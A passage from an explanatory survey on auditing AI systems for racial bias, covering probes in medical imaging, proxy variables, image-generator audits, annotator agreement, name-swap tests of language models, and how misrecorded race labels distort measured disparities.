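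*An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicting race from MRI scans of the heart relied mostly on regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Their predictions remained accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but got worse when the researchers cropped the images tightly around it.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the anatomy and kept only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that these counts alone were enough to identify race. A hospital that crops its images or deletes one region suspected of revealing race may therefore leave much of that information in the images.

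None of this shows that races are distinct biological types. Duffy and colleagues warn against that reading and point out that differences in illness between racial groups partly reflect unequal living conditions and care.

### Revealing, representing and using race

Discussions of these results often combine three claims that need separate tests:

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
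|---|---|---|
| The data reveal race | Train a model to predict race from the inputs | Whether the audited system picks up this information |
| The system represents race | Freeze the system and train a probe on its internal representation | Whether its decisions depend on this information |
| The system's decisions depend on race | Change or remove the racial information, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions | Whether the dependence harms anyone |

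The second claim does not imply the third, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network represents each patient by two numbers: *a*, which measures cloudiness in the lungs, and *b*, which is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. A probe could tell perfectly from *b* whether a patient is Black. If the network's score for pneumonia is 3*a*, changing *b* has no effect on the diagnosis. If the score is 3*a* − 0.5*b*, a Black patient gets a lower score than a white patient with equally cloudy lungs.

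Tests of the first two claims can also give very different results. Gichoya and colleagues trained whole networks to predict race, with AUCs of up to 0.99. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it and fitted a probe for race. On X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one of the datasets Gichoya and colleagues used, the probe's AUC was only 0.64. The diagnostic network had kept much less racial information than the images contained, or at least the probe could find much less.

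A successful probe doesn't show that a network learned about race during medical training. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed three networks on chest X-rays from CheXpert, another public dataset. The AUC for race was 0.78 for RAD-DINO, which specialises in radiology, and 0.76 for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network included for comparison. An auditor who reported only the first figure might blame RAD-DINO's medical training for information that almost any image network would pass on.

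To test the third claim, a researcher can erase race from the representation. Askari and Golnari used a method called LEACE, which alters the representation so that a linear probe (one that adds up the numbers with fixed weights) can no longer recover a chosen characteristic. They erased race, sex and age together and trained new probes:

| Network | Type of probe | AUC for race before erasure | AUC for race after erasure |
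|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| BiomedCLIP | Nonlinear | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| RAD-DINO | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The linear probes did little better than guessing, but the nonlinear ones, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered some racial information. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that race is absent.

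Another approach is to deliberately make race useful for a model's predictions. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using datasets with different degrees of racial imbalance. It found that both race and sex could become shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the diagnosis in the training data but aren't medically relevant. This shows that a diagnostic model can learn to use race, but not whether a particular hospital's model does.

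### Whether it harms diagnosis

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, producing different health outcomes. They based this on earlier reports of unequal errors. Their own experiments didn't test it, and they acknowledged that they had found no new disparities.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many diagnostic networks with different settings, then measured how strongly each one represented race and how unequally it missed disease. For fluid around the lungs, networks that represented race more strongly also had larger gaps in missed diagnoses between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation doesn't prove that the racial information caused the gaps, because a training setting could affect both.

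They also found that networks with less demographic information tended to be fairer on data from other hospitals. The averages behind this finding cover 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and demographic characteristic. Only one of the five outside datasets recorded race, so at most eight of the 42 combinations involved it, and the finding is mainly about age and sex.

Erasure provides stronger evidence about cause, and here too the clearest result concerns age. Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients whom a system classifies as healthy. With BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group, and erasure cut the gap to 5.4 points. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4, but this result was too uncertain to rule out no change. With RAD-DINO, the racial gap barely changed,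 from 10.6 points to 9.6.

Because three characteristics were erased at once, even a clear fall in the racial gap might have come from removing age. Erasure also left patients aged 80 and over worse off with BiomedCLIP, moving their rate from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it.

The gap might also have little to do with how well a model recognises disease in each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC for diagnosis, so the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in every group. But each model used the same threshold for everyone, and false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences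 were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease.

In an invented example, a model gives four healthy patients in one group scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four sick patients scores from 0.5 to 0.8. In a second group, every score is 0.2 higher. Within each group, the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one. But a threshold of 0.45 produces no false alarms in the first group and flags two of the four healthy patients in the second.

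The pattern appeared even when the image network had random weights and the researchers trained only the final classifier. Racial differences in error can therefore arise even when a network has not learned to recognise race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking each group's threshold before retraining a model. This seems sensible, but using separate thresholds in practice would require a race label for every patient.

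Reducing the racial information in images can still make results fairer. *Drop the shortcuts* altered images during training and testing to disguise demographic information, and reported fairer results. Sutariya and Petersen had mixed results when they cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On X-rays from a second hospital, the race probe's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.59, the average racial difference in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068, and overall diagnosis was almost as good as before. At the original hospital, cropping reduced neither the probe's AUC nor the racial difference.

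### Removing race from text

The first step, removing race labels, looks easier with text because an auditor can search for words such as "Black" or "Hispanic" and delete them. The auditor then trains a probe to predict race from the remaining text, removes the words it relies on, and repeats the test. Suppose a clinic deletes "Black" from the notes on Dana Reyes, the invented person from earlier sections, but leaves in a remark about a grandfather from Manila. The notes still carry racial information, though a probe might use the remark to predict "Asian", a label that Dana doesn't choose.

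Lotfinia and colleagues trained some image networks by matching X-rays to radiologists' written reports. In some runs they removed demographic terms from the reports, and in others they added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. With both kinds of edited report, false positive rates still differed by race, while the ranking of patients still did not differ significantly. The experiment does not show whether a probe could have recovered race from the edited reports.

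Models that learn from language can also represent race without race labels. CheXzero learned to interpret X-rays from the reports that accompany them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, froze the model and trained a linear probe on its representation. They used 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each demographic group, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in age or sex. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. They also found that the rate of missed disease varied more across demographic groups for CheXzero than for radiologists. They suggest that the demographic information in the representation could explain this, but probing alone can't confirm it.

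An auditor can apply the same tests to a language model that reads medical notes or CVs. They record the model's internal activations for each document, train a probe to predict race from them, erase the information the probe used, and check whether the model's recommendations change.

### What the choice of label does to the test

A probe trained on self-identified race tests whether the data can be used to predict people's own answers, while one trained on ascribed race tests whether the data contain the cues observers respond to. The two probes can give different results for the same inputs.

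Suppose that 200 people apply for a job, and the only racial clue in their applications is whether they have a Spanish surname. Fifty call themselves Hispanic. A recruiter who reads the applications also labels 50 people Hispanic, but relies heavily on surnames:

| | Hispanic by self-identification | Hispanic according to the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Hispanic group with a Spanish surname | 30/50 = 60% | 42/50 = 84% |
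| Share of everyone else with a Spanish surname | 15/150 = 10% | 3/150 = 2% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.91 |

(For a single yes-or-no clue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares.)

The AUC of 0.91 is more relevant if the auditor is worried that recruiters will discriminate by surname, and the 0.75 if the worry is that a company could work out what applicants chose not to disclose. But the recruiter based the labels on the same information that the probe receives, so the 0.91 partly measures how consistently the recruiter followed a rule about surnames.

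With X-rays, the labels would differ in the opposite direction. Three radiologists guessed race from Yang, Liu and colleagues' 480 images only slightly better than chance, although the probe could recover it. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled X-rays, while the radiologists had no training for the task. Even so, the result suggests that radiologists who see only the image are unlikely to discriminate by race, while a model that analyses the same image could. A nurse who has met the patient has more than the image to judge race by, and a probe trained on the nurse's labels would test whether the X-ray carries information about perceived race.

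Medical papers often call their race labels "self-reported" without establishing who supplied them. For MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues used the race recorded most often across a patient's hospital admissions, because the entries can vary. Since hospital records can mix patients' own answers with clerks' judgements, a probe trained on them may not test for self-reported race or perceived race alone. This matters most for Hispanic, Native American and multiracial patients, whose labels are the least consistent.

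### When a feature counts as a proxy

Once a probe shows that an input reveals race, somebody has to decide whether the system may use it. Postcode, income and criminal record can all carry racial information, and may also help predict whether someone will repay a loan. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, finds no agreed definition of a racial proxy among courts or programmers.

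The article distinguishes two legal concerns. The first, which resembles disparate treatment, is that a variable may be functionally equivalent to race, so a decision-maker can use it to disguise deliberate discrimination. The second, which is closer to disparate impact, is that a variable may be so strongly correlated with race that using it produces unequal outcomes. Courts have applied neither idea consistently. They have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have declined to do so for pending criminal charges and for hairstyles closely associated with one racial group.

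A statistical check can make the question more precise. The auditor asks whether the variable still predicts the outcome among people of the same race. In this invented example, it does not:

| Applicants who repay | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| White | 72/90 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Black | 6/10 = 60% | 54/90 = 60% |
| All | 78/100 = 78% | 62/100 = 62% |

People in A repay more often than people in B, but within each racial group the repayment rate is the same in both areas. A lender who relies on postcode is therefore in effect relying on race. A Black applicant in B gets a worse score than a Black applicant in A, even though both are equally likely to repay.

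Variables in real data rarely give such a clean result. Income, for example, usually differs between racial groups and also predicts repayment within them. The check can measure how much of a variable's usefulness comes from race, but it can't determine how much is acceptable. It also doesn't test whether the outcome itself is biased. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a criminal record may predict future arrests within every group and still pass on the effects of discrimination.

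Some economists have proposed avoiding the definition by removing the racial content from every input. In a simple version, the lender subtracts the average income of an applicant's racial group from the applicant's own income. Suppose Dana earns $50,000, and the averages are $45,000 for Black applicants and $48,000 for Hispanic applicants. The adjusted figure is $5,000 if the lender uses Dana's own answer, and $2,000 if it uses the traffic officer's label.

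*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes a deeper objection, that purging treats race as separate from its proxies even though officials have long used those proxies to decide what race a person was. When Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, applied for US citizenship, a federal court asked the Supreme Court whether a man of his caste, ancestry and birthplace counted as white. The Supreme Court ruled that he did not. Removing the "racial part" of a person's birthplace makes little sense if birthplace helped to determine the person's race.

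This is a strong argument against calling a system race-blind after information about race has been removed from its data. It is a weaker argument against adjusting inputs at all, because an adjustment can still reduce an unfair gap between racial groups even if race is a social invention.

The main alternative is to stop sorting the inputs and compare the system's results between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues favour this for medical imaging because they doubt that anyone can remove race from the images. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that the auditor must still decide how large a difference counts as discrimination, and may treat some of it as a natural difference between races.

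In medicine, some of the difference may come from causes that a hospital could record directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that race can affect disease indirectly, for example through a patient's social and economic circumstances, and that this effect may vary by place and over time. They leave it to the people deploying a model to decide whether to use race as a proxy for such causes. A hospital that recorded patients' housing or income could test whether adding race to a model that already used this information improved diagnosis.

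## Outputs that assign race or are read as racial

Auditors need to check a system's outputs as well as its inputs. Some systems output a racial category, and others output pictures in which viewers see a race. When the output is only a score or a decision, an auditor can change a racial cue in the input and see whether the result changes.

### Systems that name a race

Face-analysis tools estimate a person's race, sex or age from a photograph. Scheuerman and colleagues describe businesses that use such tools to aim advertising at particular groups, and surveillance systems in China built to pick out people who look Uyghur. The race estimate is ascribed race, even though no human looks at the face, because a classifier such as FairFace's is trained to reproduce its annotators' labels.

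Automated diversity audits apply racial categories to books. Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms in the Stacks*, studied the audits that three companies (Baker & Taylor, Ingram and OverDrive) sold to American public libraries. As far as the researchers knew, none of the audits used AI. They worked roughly like this:

1. Software matches the books in a library's catalogue, usually by ISBN, against the company's own lists, such as books that won diversity awards or that its staff picked out.
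2. It also checks each book's subject headings. Baker & Taylor, for example, put a book with the heading "Cooking, Middle Eastern; Arab American" in its "Middle Eastern & North African" category.
3. The company reports how many of the library's books fall into each category, and recommends books to buy where there are few.

The label is applied to the book. "Black Interest" could refer to the author, the characters or the subject, and software can assign it by matching headings without distinguishing among the three. One company counted *What Really Happened in Wuhan*, an Australian journalist's book about the origins of COVID-19, under "Asian Interest". The book's headings included "TRAVEL / Asia / East / China".

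Headings can also leave race out. The Library of Congress headings for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* include African Americans and slavery, but the publishing industry's include only literary and popular fiction. An audit that relied only on the industry's headings would not count it as a Black book.

Walsh and colleagues also surveyed 99 library workers, 40 of whom said their library had used a commercial audit. Ninety percent of respondents who rated these audits found them effective at producing quick results, but 41% thought they responded poorly to the needs of local communities, and 40% trusted them less than an audit by library staff. A librarian serving a Tribal Nation objected that under the category "Indigenous," a book about Cherokee life counts as relevant to the Mandan people of North Dakota. Another asked why one company put books about basketball only in its "Black interest" category.

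The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not represent libraries in general. The researchers also didn't check a sample of labels against the books, so they can't give an error rate.

Recording the author, characters and subject separately would make the results easier to interpret, but would not settle how to label an author. Walsh and colleagues give the example of the novelist Nella Larsen. People usually call her Black today, but in the 1920s they often called her "mulatta", an offensive term from a different system of classification. Some critics also object on privacy grounds to researching authors' identities.

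### Pictures of people who do not exist

The person in a generated picture has no racial identity, no ancestry and no opinion about how others see them, so only two of the five dimensions of race apply, ascribed race and phenotype. Image search, however, usually returns photographs of real people who could say how they identify, though an auditor rarely has a way to ask them.

The most direct way to label generated images is to have people look at them, but audits often involve thousands of images, so researchers commonly use software instead. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, automated audits use models that answer questions about a picture, trained classifiers, and comparisons of embeddings, like those that ℓBISG uses for surnames.

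Embeddings let a researcher group images without labelling each one. The researcher might first generate faces from prompts that name a race and sort them into clusters of similar images, then generate faces from a neutral prompt such as "a lawyer" and see which clusters they are nearest to. This avoids assigning a race to each face, but the researcher still uses racial categories to describe what a cluster contains.

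### An audit of three image generators

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares images from three models with US census figures. The prompts used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, as in "A person from Baltimore", and each model generated 100 images per prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each face as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other.

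They summarised the results with total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of images labelled as race x, Q(x) is the census share, and the sum runs over all categories. The arithmetic is the same as for the dissimilarity index, with races in place of tracts. A TVD of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Generator | Occupations | Places | Surnames | Overall |
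|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

All three models tended to underrepresent Black-looking people relative to census figures. Imagen did so on every prompt for which the census share was above 5%.

Measuring skin tone showed differences that the racial categories missed. The researchers calculated the lightness of the skin in each image on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among faces labelled Black, the average was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but showed the darkest skin and the widest range of skin tones. Lighting and shadows can distort these measurements.

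One weakness of the comparison with the census is that census figures record how people classify themselves, while the image labels record how faces look to viewers. Suppose a generator drew perfect likenesses of a town's residents, 60% of whom identify as white and 40% as Hispanic. If viewers took a fifth of the Hispanic residents for white, they would label 68% of the images white and 32% Hispanic. The TVD from the census figures would be 0.08, even though the generator had made no mistake. A fifth is realistic, judging by Feliciano's study of dating photographs.

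In this audit, Gemini seems to have made the opposite error, labelling too many faces Hispanic. Two members of the research team labelled 300 of the images, and Gemini labelled more of them Hispanic than either person did, including some that they considered white. The finding that Imagen produced too many Hispanic faces for place names is therefore one of the less secure results.

Worldwide comparisons are harder still, because there are no global statistics on race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) audited 56,000 faces from eight models. Its reference figures generally assign each country's whole population to one race, but use national statistics for a few countries such as the United States. The figures for the faces and the reference figures therefore both depend largely on ascribed race.

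### Checking the labels

Since a generated face has no true race, some researchers treat the race named in the prompt as the correct label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" to produce 1,832 faces. FairFace and CLIP, a general-purpose image model, labeled 95–96% of the faces with the race in the prompt, and DeepFace did so for 88%.

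These figures probably overstate how well the tools would do in an audit. A generator prompted for a Black woman may produce a face that almost anyone would call Black, while the prompt "a nurse" could produce a more ambiguous one. The test also can't separate the classifier's mistakes from the generator's.

Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on photographs of real people and found that it was much less accurate for Latino and Indian people than for other groups. Nineteen human raters identified 89–97% of white, Black and Asian faces correctly but also often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The researchers therefore merged the last three groups into "Others". This made the labels more reliable, but a generator could replace every Indian face with a Latino one without changing any of the audit's figures.

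### How to report disagreement

For Mucher and colleagues' 300 images, Cohen's kappa (a version of Fleiss' kappa for two raters) was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled people in a large collection of web images, found a smaller difference, with a kappa of 0.654 between humans and 0.638 between humans and its classifier. When a classifier agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, a better classifier can't remove much of the remaining uncertainty.

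As with court records, an audit should also give a figure for each category. Mucher and colleagues' kappa for "Hispanic" was only 0.463. A confusion matrix would show which labels the annotators mixed up.

The report should include both the percentage of matching labels and kappa. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, coders agreed on race for 68% of the figures, with a kappa of 0.53. The researchers published both numbers and left race out of their analysis. For age, the coders agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38. Nearly all the figures looked between 20 and 30, so the coders would often have agreed by chance.

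An auditor should also keep every annotator's labels, not only the majority label. Suppose three people label 100 faces. All three label 80 of them "white". For the other 20, the same two annotators choose "Hispanic" and the third chooses "white". By majority vote, 20% of the faces are Hispanic. Averaging the votes gives 13%, and the third annotator's labels alone give 0%. If the audit's conclusion depends on which figure is used, the auditor should tell readers.

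High agreement among annotators is not always reassuring, because they may have learned to apply the same company rule. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes how data-labelling companies monitor workers for consistency and retrain those who disagree. It's therefore best to report agreement from before any retraining or discussion, along with who the annotators were. The report should also say what the labels mean. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) explains in one sentence that its labels are automatic estimates of perceived attributes, not self-identified ones.

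### Changing the name and comparing decisions

A hiring score doesn't state an applicant's race, but it may depend on the race that the applicant's name suggests. Social scientists test for this with correspondence audits, in which they send out applications that are equivalent except for the name. The best-known is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

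Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, applied the method to language models that make decisions. They wrote profiles of 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients, without names, pronouns, ages or locations. They then made six versions of each profile, with names chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decided whether to interview the candidate, approve the loan or escalate the case, and gave a score.

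The researchers varied the instructions to see whether more elaborate deliberation would increase bias. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked the model to reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it would request more information. The model always gave a single reply and used no tools, so the benchmark tests decisions more than it tests agents working through a long task.

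They collected 7,909 decisions from three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A model may score the same profile differently each time, so they also repeated identical requests to measure this random variation.

An earlier draft of the paper compared the range of scores across six names with the difference between two repeated runs, and mistakenly treated a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of bias. Six numbers tend to spread out more than two. For example, two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For normally distributed scores, the ratio is about 2.25 even if names have no effect, which explains nearly all of the original result.

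The corrected analysis covered 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt. To test for a consistent effect, the researchers shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often this produced differences between group averages as large as the real ones. After they adjusted for the number of tests, four combinations showed an effect, all in hiring. In each, the names suggesting white men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

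In one combination, the decisions also differed enough that the ratio of selection rates fell below the four-fifths line. When asked to decide immediately, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. More deliberation did not steadily increase the differences, and no model requested information significantly more often for one group than another.

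This is weak evidence that the models favour or disfavour any particular group. The shuffling test shows that the labels matter, but not which group reliably scores lowest. When Haiku used step-by-step reasoning, its result narrowly missed statistical significance, and Black men's names scored lowest, by 4.5 points. The tests found no effect in lending or triage, but this is also inconclusive. With 12 profiles each, they would probably have caught a large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

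### What the names signal

Morla and colleagues checked their 30 names by showing them, without a profile, to four language models and ten volunteers. Both the models and the volunteers identified the intended race in every rating. But the names also suggested other things:

| Volunteers' ratings | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended race recognised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
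| Seen as foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Average familiarity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |

The volunteers also associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and white names in none. One model classified 93% of the Black names as lower-status, while another classified none that way. The Hispanic names suggested immigration so strongly that the researchers do not interpret results for those names as effects of race.

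Even perfect recognition of race has a drawback, since it depends on choosing unusual names. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state from 1994 to 2012 had a first name more common among Black mothers than white ones. Some names used in audits are also not exclusively Black. About 20% of children named Jamal and 39% of those named Leroy did not have a Black mother, and both names are in AgentFairBench.

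Gaddis asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race they associated with various names. Respondents were more likely to see names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which less educated Black mothers favoured, as Black than names like Jalen and Nia, which were popular with highly educated Black mothers. Audits that choose the most recognisable Black names therefore tend to choose names associated with less education.

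People also infer social class from racially distinctive names. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) combined five studies with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education and income than those with white or Asian names, and placed those with Hispanic names lower still. Gaddis, in *Signaling Class*, questions the validity of thousands of experiments for this reason.

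Other researchers think the problem is smaller. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their study. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, examined whether responses in a large audit depended on anything besides race, and Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that class signals do not affect how people respond. Both sides could be right, since a person may associate a name with poverty without acting on it. But the behavior of employers or officials is weak evidence of how a language model will behave, since the model may weigh the same cues differently.

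### What a name audit can show

A name audit can show that a name caused a decision to change, because everything else in the application stays the same. This is harder to show in an audit of real applicants. But a name audit measures the response to perceived race together with the response to anything else the name suggests, such as class or birthplace.

An audit that uses distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, also reveals little about how a system treats people who identify as Black but have other names, such as Dana Reyes. Suppose a system accepts applicants with distinctively Black names 10 percentage points less often and treats all other names alike. If 18.9% of Black applicants have such names, this lowers the overall acceptance rate for Black applicants by only about 1.9 points. The true gap could be larger if the system also recognises race from an address, a college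 or a video.

Matching names on class can separate some of the cues. DaQuan and Jabari are almost equally common among Black mothers in Gaddis's birth records (92% of the children with each name). But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. An auditor can pair each with a white name that has a similar educational profile. The interview rates below are invented:

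| | Names favoured by less educated mothers | Names favoured by more educated mothers |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | 56% |
| Black names | 42% | 52% |
| Gap | 8 points | 4 points |

Comparing the lower-status Black names with the higher-status white ones would have given a gap of 14 points, part of which reflects class.

The gap of 4 points may be smaller because fewer recruiters recognise the name as Black, rather than because higher-status Black applicants face less discrimination. If only half of the recruiters recognise Jabari as a Black name, and the others treat it like a white one, the gap among those who recognise it is 8 points. The auditor therefore needs to test what the names suggest to the same kind of recruiter, or to the same language model, that makes the decisions. Gaddis found that only 17.5% of 89 earlier audits had tested how people perceived the names used.

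Stating an applicant's education can also weaken the class signal that a name carries. Crabtree and colleagues told respondents which degree a person had. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with white names, but the gap was much smaller if the degree came from an Ivy League university.

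## How the choice of label changes the measured disparity

In a name audit, the researcher decides which race each application suggests. An auditor who studies real applicants has to sort them into groups, and who ends up in each group depends on which race labels the auditor uses. The measured gap between the groups can therefore shrink, grow or disappear even though the system's decisions stay the same.

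### A recorded group is a mixture

A hypothetical employer has 1,000 applicants, all of whom state their own race on a confidential form. The employer's system selects 360 of the 600 applicants who identify as white (60%) and 180 of the 400 who identify as Hispanic (45%). The selection-rate ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

The auditor never sees the form and works from the employer's records, in which a receptionist entered each applicant's race by looking. The receptionist recorded all 600 white applicants as white, but also 240 of the 400 Hispanic applicants. (This is not an extreme error rate. Courts recorded about 69 of every 100 Hispanic defendants as white.)

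The group recorded as white now has 840 members, of whom 600 identify as white and 240 as Hispanic. To get its selection rate, the auditor counts the selected people of both kinds and divides by 840. The same arithmetic works for any recorded group j:

rate for recorded group j = Σ nⱼₖ × rⱼₖ / nⱼ = Σ wⱼₖ × rⱼₖ

Here nⱼₖ is the number of people recorded as j who identify as k, and rⱼₖ is their selection rate. The weight wⱼₖ is nⱼₖ divided by nⱼ, the number of people recorded as j. The selection rate for recorded group j is therefore the average of the rates rⱼₖ, weighted by wⱼₖ.

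The formula requires no assumption about why the labels disagree. The measured disparity depends on how the system treated the 240 people whom the two labels classify differently. Two possibilities lead to opposite results:

| | Self-identified race | Recorded race, random errors | Recorded race, errors linked to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 360/600 = 60% | 468/840 = 55.7% | 492/840 = 58.6% |
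| Hispanic applicants selected | 180/400 = 45% | 72/160 = 45% | 48/160 = 30% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The system selects 540 people in every column.

### Random errors

In the middle column, the receptionist's errors have nothing to do with selection. The system selects 45% of the 240 Hispanic applicants recorded as white (108 people) and 45% of the 160 recorded as Hispanic (72 people). The Hispanic rate stays at 45%, but the white rate falls:

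(600/840) × 60% + (240/840) × 45% = 55.7%

The ratio rises to 0.81 and the system passes the four-fifths rule, although nobody has been treated any better. The disparity is partly hidden because 240 people from the group with the lower selection rate now count towards the other group's average.

With two groups and random errors, the size of the shrinkage follows from the precision of the labels, meaning the share of people with each label who identify that way:

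measured gap = true gap × (precision for white + precision for Hispanic − 1)

In the example, precision is 600/840 = 0.714 for white and 1 for Hispanic, so a true gap of 15 percentage points becomes a measured gap of 15 × 0.714 = 10.7 points. An auditor who knows the precision can recover the true gap by calculating 10.7/0.714 = 15. Court records have a precision of 80% for white defendants and 94% for Hispanic defendants. At those rates, a gap of 15 points would shrink to about 11 if all the mistakes were between those two groups.

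### Errors linked to the outcome

In the last column, the system selects 48 of the 160 applicants recorded as Hispanic (30%), but 132 of the 240 Hispanic applicants recorded as white (55%). The total is still 180 out of 400. This is differential misclassification, in which the disagreement between two labels is related to the outcome being audited.

The ratio of 0.51 reveals a disparity that does not appear when applicants are grouped by their own answers. All 400 people call themselves Hispanic, yet the system was much more likely to select those whom the receptionist took for white. If the receptionist saw what the decision-makers saw, this pattern is what we would expect when treatment depends on perceived race. The average of 45% hides the disparity because it combines people whom the employer treated almost like white applicants with people whom it treated far worse.

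Other explanations are possible. The receptionist may have filled in the race field after the decision and been influenced by it, or the applicants recorded as Hispanic may have differed in another way, such as having less experience. To test these explanations, the auditor would need to find out when the receptionist made the entries and compare applicants with similar qualifications.

Differential misclassification can also hide a disparity. Suppose most of the applicants the receptionist recorded as Hispanic spoke Spanish, and speaking Spanish was an advantage in the job. If the system selected 88 of those 160 people and 92 of the other 240, the ratio by recorded race would be 1.02. An auditor who knows only that the receptionist misrecorded 240 people can't tell whether the measured disparity is too large or too small.

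### The equal opportunity gap

The formula also applies to equal opportunity if the auditor counts only qualified applicants. Suppose 300 white and 200 Hispanic applicants are qualified, and the system accepts 80% and 65% of them, respectively. The receptionist recorded 120 of the qualified Hispanic applicants as white.

| Qualified applicants accepted | Self-identified race | Recorded race, random errors | Recorded race, errors linked to acceptance |
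|---|---|---|---|
| White | 240/300 = 80% | 318/420 = 75.7% | 330/420 = 78.6% |
| Hispanic | 130/200 = 65% | 52/80 = 65% | 40/80 = 50% |
| Gap | 15 points | 10.7 points | 28.6 points |

The weights now come from qualified applicants alone. A confusion matrix for all applicants may give the wrong weights, because the receptionist could have made different mistakes when labeling people with more experience or better clothes.

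Similar problems arise when the labels are probabilities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) derives the error that race probabilities introduce into fairness measures for medical algorithms. The error in the share of truly positive cases that a system misses depends on how wrong the probabilities are, on average, among the cases it misses and among those it catches. Probabilities that are right on average for everyone can still be wrong on average among the missed cases or the caught ones.

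### The same mixture in a regression

Auditors often want to compare racial groups after allowing for differences such as age. They then use regression, which estimates a coefficient for each group: its average difference from a reference group, usually white people, with the other factors held constant. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, showed that misclassified labels mix these coefficients too. In the simplest case, without other factors, the expected estimate for people labelled j is:

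estimate for group j = Σ nⱼₖ × βₖ / nⱼ

Here βₖ is the true average for people who identify as k. The formula leaves out any link between the labelling errors and the outcome.

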